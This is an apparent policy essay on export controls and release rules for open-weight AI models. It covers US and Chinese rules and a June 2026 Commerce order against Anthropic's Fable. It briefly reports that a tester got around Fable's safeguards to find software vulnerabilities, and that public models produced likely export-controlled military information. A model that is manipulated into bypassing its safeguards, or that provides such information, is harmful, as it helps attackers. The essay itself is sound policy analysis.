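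*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay on the website of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, argues that doctors and bridge engineers know how to do terrible things, but their years of training also give them a code of ethics. Someone who gets the same knowledge from a model has not had that training. According to the essay, AI companies' guardrails probably won't solve this problem in the long term, because people will be able to run small, cheap open models on their own computers.

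The NCSC is more optimistic about defence. It found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also "noisy", because an agent that tries every entrance in quick succession leaves many traces. But the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

This is good evidence for spending more on ordinary security, with some qualifications. The NCSC learns mainly about attacks that someone noticed, so it may be missing others. Preventable attacks still do damage, and many organisations have tolerated known weaknesses for years. Martin adds that David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials, recently expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Security updates also carry risks. Johnson mentions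 outages in the United States that seem to result partly from organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found.

The NCSC's findings are weaker evidence for restricting open weights, because some of the attackers used hosted models through resellers and the agency did not say how many. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) also describes underground markets for altered models and AI hacking services, while noting that open models give attackers more options outside monitored services. If a government restricted open weights, some attackers would switch to resold access. The restriction would still help if providers could detect these attackers and close their accounts, but the growth of the resale business suggests that providers often fail to.

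### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models is the time defenders have to prepare. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measured how many days open models had taken to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. The research group Epoch AI separately compared hacking skills, as described in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, compared the length of the tasks models can complete.

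| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general scores | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general scores | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Z.AI's GLM-5.3, hacking skills | 6–7 months |

The lag seems to have shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate, also from Epoch AI, of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Barry's figure is more relevant than a general score for an official worried about cyberattacks. By that figure, defenders have about twice as long as they would by Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro.

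Mozilla's figures also allow a rough forecast. It estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks

2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.74 times as long.

Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would gain about 5 percent a month on closed ones and catch up in about eleven months. That projection is probably too simple, because a developer that learns partly by distilling a rival's model may find it easier to catch up than to overtake. But officials should not assume the current delay will last.

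The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose organisations fix half of their remaining known weaknesses every 60 days. About 34 percent would remain after 93 days, and about 10 percent after six and a half months. But a longer delay doesn't help organisations that fix nothing, and owners should have fixed most of the weaknesses in the NCSC's account sooner.

Defenders also need access to the closed models, or to people who have tested them, to know what to fix. Z.AI arranged something like this for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let selected security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access through an API, and published the weights last. Staging a release this way gives defenders some warning even when the developer has planned from the start to publish the weights, although Z.AI decided for itself when the model was ready.

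The next delay between the release of frontier models and comparable open models may matter more than earlier ones. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations. If open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, people will be able to download models with similar abilities by about the summer of 2027.

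### When a release rule would add protection

Rules on use and better security would probably have done more than release control against the computer attacks seen so far. Those attacks used old weaknesses and often old models, and no release rule can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The case for release control is stronger for a future model that could find new weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them, because good routine security would then prevent a smaller share of the harm.

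*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog dri.es, proposes directing most rules at whoever controls a decision, such as the company that builds a product. It would let the government block a release only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time, and only on extraordinary evidence.

Tse and colleagues would intervene at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They would also adjust this threshold as society's defences change, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable once hospitals and utilities had improved their security.

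The lower threshold seems more sensible if tests of altered models are unreliable, as Casper and colleagues' comparison suggests. But it will also keep some harmless models from the businesses and researchers who would have used them.

Small increases in danger can also compound. If each of six releases adds 10 percent to the number of people who can carry out a certain attack, the total rises by 77 percent, though no single release looked alarming. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

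A release rule must also cover the developers of the most capable open models. On Raschka's figures, if Moonshot had not published K3.1 Pro and Ergo were the next-best open model, the best downloadable weights would have been 177 days behind the closed frontier instead of 93, giving defenders another 84 days. An American rule that stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo but could not stop Moonshot would have gained them no time.

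## Why export controls exempted published weights

Export officials faced the problem of foreign competitors long before Moonshot existed. The United States can forbid an American company to send something abroad, but the ban achieves little if buyers can get the same thing from another country. This is one reason American export rules exempt most published material. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the government's first general control on model weights, also exempted published weights.

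### Commodities, software and technology

The Export Administration Regulations sort the items they cover into three kinds. A commodity is a physical article, such as a processor. Software means programs stored in some form. Technology means the information people need to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint, a manual or an engineer's advice.

Each controlled item has a code. The first digit gives the field (4 for computers, for example), and the letter after it gives the kind of item, with D for software and E for technology. For example, 5D002 covers encryption software, and the Diffusion Rule created 4E091, a computer technology entry, for model weights.

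A separate provision, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, excludes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Putting it in an open library, presenting it at an open conference and posting it on a public website all count. So does sending a manuscript to a journal, if the author means it to be public once the journal accepts it. Ron Fouchier, who needed a Dutch export licence to send his bird flu paper to Science, would not have needed one under this provision.

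With two exceptions, the published exclusion applies no matter how dangerous the material is. One is published encryption software, which stays under the regulations unless its source code is public and meets certain conditions. This rule is what remains of the controls that Bernstein and Junger challenged in the 1990s. It is now a light burden, because since 2021 people who publish such code have had to notify the government only if it uses non-standard cryptography.

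The other exception, added in 2020, covers files for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, that are posted online and "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. An engineering textbook on pistols remains exempt from the controls. Model weights resemble the printable file more than the textbook. The Commerce Department could therefore add a third exception for dangerous weights without redesigning the regulations, although it might have to defend the change against a First Amendment challenge.

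### What the Diffusion Rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, called AI models "software programs" in its explanation of the rule but listed their weights as technology. The two descriptions can be reconciled, since the weights alone are not a program. Still, the technology label fits awkwardly, because in export law the term normally means information that helps a person make or use something, and people hardly ever read weights for that purpose.

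American law treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This rule does not cover compiled programs. Because weights counted as technology, the bureau had to write an exemption for people employed by companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries. If weights had counted as compiled software, an Indian engineer at a laboratory in San Francisco could have worked with them freely.

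Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and sorting the training data did not. A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would normally refuse a licence for countries outside a group of 18 allies. Companies based in the United States or in those allied countries could use an exception if they met security requirements, but never for exports to China.

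The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A laboratory in the United Arab Emirates that used Nvidia processors would have needed American permission to send its own unpublished weights to Brazil.

The bureau justified this strictness by the damage one leak could do. If a terrorist organisation obtained the weights of an advanced model, it might have the model's full abilities permanently, and nobody could stop further copies from spreading. That reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to weights on a public website, where nobody has to steal them. The bureau nevertheless exempted published weights, for several reasons:

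- It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- It judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better training methods that they kept secret.
- Small research groups used open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies used them for products that the big laboratories lacked the expertise to build, such as translation software.
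- Governments and independent researchers could examine open models for risks.

It concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks and promised to keep monitoring open models, as the NTIA had recommended six months earlier. The exemption therefore rested on a forecast about open models as well as on the older principle that published material is exempt from control. A very dangerous open model would prove the forecast wrong without necessarily undermining the principle.

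The bureau also exempted some closed models to avoid burdening their developers needlessly. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy would judge which open model was the most capable. The bureau would then let developers export any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match that open model.

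Suppose matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer could then export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence, even though it was above the basic threshold. An open release in Beijing could therefore have lifted American controls on a closed model in California. The test also compared operations rather than abilities, so a company that trained inefficiently might use 4 × 10²⁶ operations to produce a model worse than the open one and still need a licence.

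### The same file, secret and posted

Suppose an American laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and no published model is as good. A bank in Brazil wants to run the model on its own machines. Under the Diffusion Rule, the laboratory would have had to apply for a licence to send the bank the weights, and officials would probably have refused.

If the laboratory posts the same file on Hugging Face, the bank can download it without a licence, and so can a hostile army. The copy on the laboratory's own drive is no longer controlled either, because its contents are now public.

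The Diffusion Rule would have burdened careful sharing the most. If the laboratory had given the weights to 500 vetted researchers around the world and forbidden them to pass the file on, that restriction would have kept the weights from counting as published, and the laboratory would have needed a licence for every recipient outside the exempted group. Özcan and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted download for models that are risky but scientifically valuable, yet it would have involved far more paperwork than giving the model to everyone.

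The bureau probably did not need to fear that developers would publish weights merely to escape the rule, since few companies would give away a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid filing an application. But the exemption would have given a company already undecided between a restricted download and full publication one more reason to publish.

The traditional defence of treating published and unpublished weights differently is that controlling public information is futile. That argument applies to weights that are already public, but not to the decision to publish them, because they become available abroad only once the developer posts them. An export rule that exempts published weights leaves that decision entirely to the developer.

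### How much fine-tuning the rule allowed

The exemption for published weights raised a further problem. A company might download an open model, train it further in private and want to send the result to an office abroad. The new weights would be secret, although most of the work behind them was public. The bureau did not want to control ordinary adaptations, so it set an allowance for extra training:

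allowance = 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 0.25 × N, whichever is higher.

N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The fixed allowance applies when N is below 8 × 10²⁵, and the percentage applies when N is above it. The two amounts are equal at that threshold.

If N were 4 × 10²⁵, a quarter of it would be only 10²⁵, so the company could use the full 2 × 10²⁵. If N were 2 × 10²⁶, the allowance would rise to 5 × 10²⁵. If the company started from a published model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it could add 4 × 10²⁵ in private and export the result without a licence. If it added 6 × 10²⁵, it would exceed the allowance, and because the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁶, it would need a licence. It could still avoid the licence by publishing the new version.

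Even the fixed allowance was generous. At the prices used earlier to examine SB 1047 (1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour from a processor that rents for $2 an hour), 2 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $29 million. That is far more than a hospital would spend adapting an open model to its medical records, but a well-funded company could afford it, and by 2026 that much computation could change what a model was able to do.

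### Rescission, and what the threshold would have missed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would burden American innovation and damage relations with the dozens of countries placed in a second tier, but it did not object to the exemption for published weights.

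The Diffusion Rule remains formally in force until the department publishes a notice removing it, and in May 2025 the department only announced that it would do so. In practice, companies could ignore the rule from the day of the announcement. The exclusion for published material is older than the rule and did not depend on it.

Later evidence suggests that the rule would have missed many of the models it was meant to control. In January 2025 the bureau treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's ability, though it said it would consider better measures if they became available. Government experts expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer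 than 10²⁶ operations, many with considerably fewer, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

Anthropic did not list the models. On the forum LessWrong, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, fell below the training compute threshold, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. If he was right, Anthropic could have stored the unpublished weights of several leading models anywhere in the world without a licence under 4E091, because training them took too little compute for the control to apply.

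Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can overlook capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

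The Diffusion Rule's fine-tuning allowance was thus at least twice the amount of training that Anthropic now thinks should bring an entire model under regulation. A lower threshold also covers more companies. At the same rate of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour per processor, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 33,000 processors, while one of 10²⁵ takes about 3,300. The bureau expected chip controls to keep its adversaries from training comparable models, but preventing this is harder when they need only a tenth as many chips.

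Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a different measure that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the month before. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later training stage in which it learns to write programs and solve science problems. Pretraining loss reflects ability more closely than a count of operations does, but Kaplan considers it a flawed basis for limits because it leaves out that later stage.

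The disclosure also weakens one of the bureau's reasons for exempting open models, which was that none of them had reached 10²⁶ operations. That was reassuring only while computation was a good guide to ability, and Kimi K3 may have stayed well below that threshold. Open models are still behind, as the bureau said, but the threshold does not measure how far.

### What foreign availability can justify

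Export officials use the term "foreign availability" when buyers can get a controlled item, or an equivalent, from another country. The bureau relied on this concept when it exempted models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, since copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected foreign models to keep improving and concluded that controls on any model behind the frontier would be ineffective.

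The argument has become stronger since then. A week after the rule took effect in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight reasoning model R1, which surprised much of the industry. By the autumn of 2026, people could download Moonshot's K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, each with more than 2 trillion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion.

American policy may have encouraged these releases. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and that open-weight models soon became central to Chinese companies' efforts to catch up. According to an analysis by Jamestown, an American research group, this is partly because China cannot match American computing hardware. Releasing its models lets developers around the world improve them, which partly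 makes up for the chip controls. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. Posting the weights lets others run the current model on their own computers.

Foreign availability justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Like Howard's argument about copying, it is a weak argument for exempting an American open model that is ahead of all foreign models, because the American developer would be making that capability available abroad. Its strength also depends on the capability. Webster cites a British and American government assessment in which recent Chinese models were significantly behind in offensive hacking, so an American model could have a foreign equal in translation or programming but none in breaking into networks.

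### Keeping Chinese models out

In the summer of 2026, the American debate turned from exporting AI models to importing them. American companies had widely adopted Chinese open models, and officials proposed several ways to stop this. An essay in Just Security lists a ban on government use, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and a national emergency declaration that would restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models. It also mentions the "puzzling idea" of using export controls on imports. An earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley went further. According to another Just Security article, it would have banned all imports of AI models from China and all exports to it, including open models.

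Export controls are a strange tool for restricting Americans' use of a foreign model because they govern what people send out of the United States. Officials might try to use an existing prohibition on knowingly buying or using an illegally exported item. They could argue that Moonshot trained K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, that K3 is a product of American technology, and that Americans who use it are benefiting from a violation. But the prohibition covers only items subject to the export regulations, which exclude published weights, so officials would first have to write an exception to that exclusion.

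An emergency declaration has a similar weakness. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using K3 would probably argue that a file of numbers is informational material. A court would then have to decide what weights are, much as it would in a First Amendment case.

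A second essay in Just Security supports restrictions. It argues that Chinese models help with romance and investment frauds more readily than comparable American ones, that their developers smuggle chips and copy American models, that the Chinese military uses them, and that the models are displacing American open-source developers. The essay concedes that an American company can inspect a Chinese open model, change it and run it entirely on American hardware, so that no data goes to China, but argues that this is not enough protection because the models are so complex.

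A ban would help with only some of these problems. The US government could easily stop its own agencies from using K3. It could also order cloud companies and the American businesses that sell access to K3 to drop it, and most large companies would comply. That would shift business to American developers and reduce the danger of a hidden flaw in, say, a bank's software.

A ban in the United States would do almost nothing about fraud, because a fraudster could still download K3 from a Chinese site. At a gigabit per second, the 1.56-terabyte file takes about three and a half hours to download. A ban also would not prevent the Chinese military from using Chinese models.

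Enforcement would also get harder as people adapted the models. If an American startup fine-tunes Qwen, gives it a new name and sells it as part of a legal research service, the customer may not know where the weights came from. Lawmakers would have to decide how much further training makes a Chinese model American. The Diffusion Rule's fine-tuning allowance dealt with a related problem, but a regulator could check compliance only if the company kept honest records.

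Restricting particular uses would therefore achieve more than a general ban. For example, such restrictions could keep untested models out of power stations and government networks, wherever the models come from.

### How Beijing's draft treats published weights

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China, too, was considering export controls on its AI models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares this to the controls the US Commerce Department had briefly placed on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the Chinese commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options it discussed went as far as barring public release.

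President Xi Jinping then spoke in favour of open source at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, but in the same speech called for better measures against losing control of AI. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance open source with those measures. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the government already watches the Chinese internet closely, but thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

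On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The controls do not cover anything that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

The thresholds resemble the American ones but cover more. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 南风窗, reports that a large model is restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The ranking would cover an efficiently trained model that fell below the operations threshold. It would also stop covering older models as rivals overtook them, much as the Diffusion Rule would have exempted closed models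 weaker than the best open one.

The magazine applies the draft to existing models. K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller but ranks in the top ten. Only ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted, because Baidu has kept its weights secret and the other developers have published theirs.

New releases come under a different rule from models already released. China's Ministry of Commerce told reporters that a developer who open-sources AI technology would get an automatic licence, approved more or less on filing (商务部). 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) draws the same distinction. Serving foreign customers through an API, an app or a website would not count as exporting the model, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported.

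| What a developer does with a covered model | American rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers foreign users from its own servers | No new restriction | Not a technology export |
| Sends secret weights abroad | Licence, with an exception for companies from allied countries | Licence, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the developer's own cloud |
| Posts weights for the first time | No licence | Automatic licence |
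| Passes on weights already posted | No licence | Outside the controls |

The main difference, shown in the third row, is that the American rule let a developer post weights without telling anyone in advance, while the Chinese draft treats first publication as an export that the state permits almost automatically. This changes little for an ordinary release, but Chinese officials would learn of it beforehand and could later make the licence less automatic without creating a new system.

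An interim procedure already works this way. Until the catalogue is final, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. The form asks for the recipient, the destination and the expected price, which doesn't suit an open release, where anyone in the world can have the file for free. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and then completed open releases. Moonshot posted the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, while the procedure was in force.

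Some of the draft's rules depend on how a technology is used or what went into it. Beijing would prohibit exports of high-performing agent technology made mainly for defence or critical infrastructure, but only restrict similar technology for other purposes. It would also prohibit exports of any model, however small, trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and of AI technology for generating malicious code. In its answers, the ministry does not explain whether a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at writing such code could still get an automatic licence for open release, which may become the most important question in the draft for K3's successors.

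CNAS sees the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights, though Beijing has so far exempted old releases and let new ones through. The automatic licence still makes foreign availability depend partly on the Chinese government. If Beijing began to hold back models with strong hacking abilities, the best downloadable model might be an American one. A rule on its release would then give defenders time, which it cannot do while Moonshot publishes freely.

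## Whether answering a prompt counts as an export

Under China's October draft, a company that answers foreign users from its own servers is not exporting its model. American law was less clear in June 2026. That month, the Commerce Department used export rules to cut foreigners off from two hosted models whose weights Anthropic had never published. The department backed down within three weeks, before any court had decided what a provider sends abroad when it answers a prompt.

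### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June. Anthropic described it as an order to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including those employed by Anthropic (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

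The letter formally required a licence for such access by anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and by any organisation incorporated elsewhere. It therefore applied to a French student in Ohio as well as a company in Beijing. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

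The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the method could help make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards and used it to identify a handful of minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about these before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

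If the warning came from Amazon, it deserves some weight, because Amazon had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. But switching off Fable would have protected very little if GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The order also looked less like a neutral safety measure because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

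The Commerce Department later authorised some access, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive.

### What it means to release a technology

The directive depended on the legal claims that the models were items the government controlled and that giving people access to them counted as exporting them.

The department dealt with the first by sending an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says officials have often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes before issuing a broader public rule. The essay calls the breadth of the Anthropic order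 unprecedented.

The legal grounds Commerce cited were narrower than its order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. In the letter, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreigner. Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had. It also cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This power is a more plausible basis for controlling the models, but it does not make using them an export.

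When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to find a mistake in some code, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and an answer goes back to Toronto, but the weights stay on the servers. If the programmer is instead a Canadian visiting Seattle, the answer may not leave the country, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code.

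In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. For example, a visitor who glances at a machine on a factory tour has probably not learned how to build one, though they might by studying the engineering drawings. The Bureau also explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

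The deemed-export rule also does not cover object code, which a foreign employee can run without being able to read how it works. Sending controlled object code abroad can still be an export, because the recipient then has a copy.

The rules for cloud services developed similarly. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. In its view, a company could also let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting it, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

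| What a foreign person gets | Usual treatment before June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Controlled source code, in the United States | Deemed export |
| Controlled object code, in the United States | Not a deemed export |
| Controlled object code, sent abroad | Export |
| Computing power over a network | Service outside the regulations |
| Remote use of software on an American server, without any code or controlled technology | Not an export |

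An ordinary Fable user fits the last row best. The government could answer that the bureau formed these views with much less capable software in mind, and that an agency may change its interpretation. But companies had relied on the old interpretation for years, and a confidential letter to one of them gave the others no explanation of what had changed.

### Controlling the weights

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, particular answers, and any access to the running model. The law fits weights best, because someone who receives them has a working copy of the technology. If Anthropic sent Fable's weights to an office in London, it would be hard to deny that something had left the country.

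This would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with the weights in the United States, not Fable's customers, who never receive the weights. The Diffusion Rule had exempted such employees, but the June letter expressly covered them.

Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Over time, it could also make it harder for American laboratories to recruit abroad. Some restrictions might still be sensible, because one employee who copied the weights could give another country the whole model. But a company can guard against theft by limiting who may copy the weights, without stopping every foreign employee from using the model.

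### When an answer is controlled technology

The government has a better argument about answers under the text of the regulations. An answer can contain information that the regulations class as technology regardless of who or what wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a detailed design for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The difficulty about release doesn't arise either, because the user plainly receives the answer.

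The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models from four leading American developers would produce export-controlled information. Working with a specialist in the State Department's arms-export rules, it asked the models straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment and did not try to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled in at least one category.

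The test shows that models can produce text that looks like controlled information. Nobody built anything from the text, so its usefulness is untested, but even an incomplete design might help an engineer who can correct its mistakes. The institute also did not try to measure how often models would produce such text in ordinary use.

If such an answer is an export, someone must be the exporter. The user in another country is the recipient, so the essay concludes that responsibility most plausibly falls on the company that built the model, decides who can use it, and chooses its safeguards. Civil penalties for export violations do not require proof of fault, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

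A company might reply that its models learned from public material, which the export rules exempt. The essay argues that this defence will sometimes fail, because a model may combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, or go beyond its sources. Some training material may also fall outside the State Department's narrower exemption for public information. And a private answer to one person is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

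The first of these reasons is the most important and the hardest to apply. Suppose a model takes five facts from five public papers and puts them in the right order. A librarian could have found the papers, but the user would still have had to work out how the facts fit together. An official deciding whether the answer is new controlled technology would have to judge how much the ordering contributed.

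Nobody can make such judgments for every prompt. Classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, and whether sending it requires a licence also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Information that a company may freely send to a Canadian in Canada might need a licence for a South African in the United States and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

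Suppose a provider gives 100 million answers a day, and its filters flag one in 100,000 for expert review, or 1,000 a day. If each review takes two hours, the provider would need 250 experts working eight-hour days, and users would have to wait for their answers. The provider could instead block whole subjects, but the controls cover so much of aerospace, computing and manufacturing that this would also stop much lawful work.

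The essay therefore recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and accepting that filters will sometimes fail. It also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models give similar answers. Laboratories could more easily manage the risk from their own employees, whose identities they know. They could log how employees use unreleased models and screen those who work on sensitive subjects, as universities and military contractors already do.

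This does little to justify the June directive. The letter named the two models but did not identify a kind of answer or a controlled item that an answer might help someone make. Harvard Law Review adds that answers a model has not yet generated are only potentially available, and the bureau has said that potential access is not a release. A directive covering detailed help with a particular class of cyberweapon would have had a stronger legal basis and left most uses unrestricted.

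The theory also produces an odd result for open weights. Suppose an American company publishes a model and also hosts it as a service. If a user abroad asks the service a question and receives controlled information, the company may have made an illegal export. If the user downloads the model and asks it the same question, the answer never crosses a border and the published weights are exempt. The company may therefore face more legal risk from the hosted service, even though that is the only version it can monitor.

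### Access and the argument from distillation

Commerce's broadest theory would make any foreign use of the model an export. The best technical argument for it is based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers. The rival never sees the weights but may end up with many of the same abilities, so access gradually transfers what the control is meant to protect.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing hosted models to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, slowly and imperfectly, but the regulations do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a release. By the same reasoning, the possibility of extraction should not be enough to make access to a hosted model a release.

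The comparison with reverse engineering is persuasive as a reading of the regulations but less persuasive about the danger. Someone who reconstructs a program's source code learns how that program works, whereas a laboratory that distils a leading model may obtain a model with a general ability to write software or find security flaws, and can then publish it. Congress might reasonably want to treat distillation more strictly than reverse engineering, but it would have to change the law to do so.

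Distillation is also a poor reason to cut off ordinary users. At 1,000 prompts a day, one user would need almost 44 years to collect the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of taking. The laboratories allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts, but identity checks and limits on bulk use would address that more directly than a ban based on nationality, especially since people who open fraudulent accounts can also claim to be American.

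The government could also defend a complete ban as a precaution. If Fable's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, officials could not predict which foreign user might get one, so they might suspend everyone's access until Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Rozenshtein points out that this defense depends on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. It also does not solve the legal problem, because a good reason to stop people using a model does not make their use an export.

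Commerce might have tried other laws. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, under a statute that reaches many transactions besides exports. But that statute protects "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. An existing emergency order on communications technology would be hard to stretch to cover every foreigner, because it was designed for imports and relies on officials identifying particular foreign adversaries.

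### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June. The company is an American startup that makes technology for litigation, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Its complaint calls Fable "integral to building and operating its platform" and asserts a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

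Legion employs remote developers in Canada. They would have remained locked out even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality and restore access for Americans.

The company argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export regulations, allows, and that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

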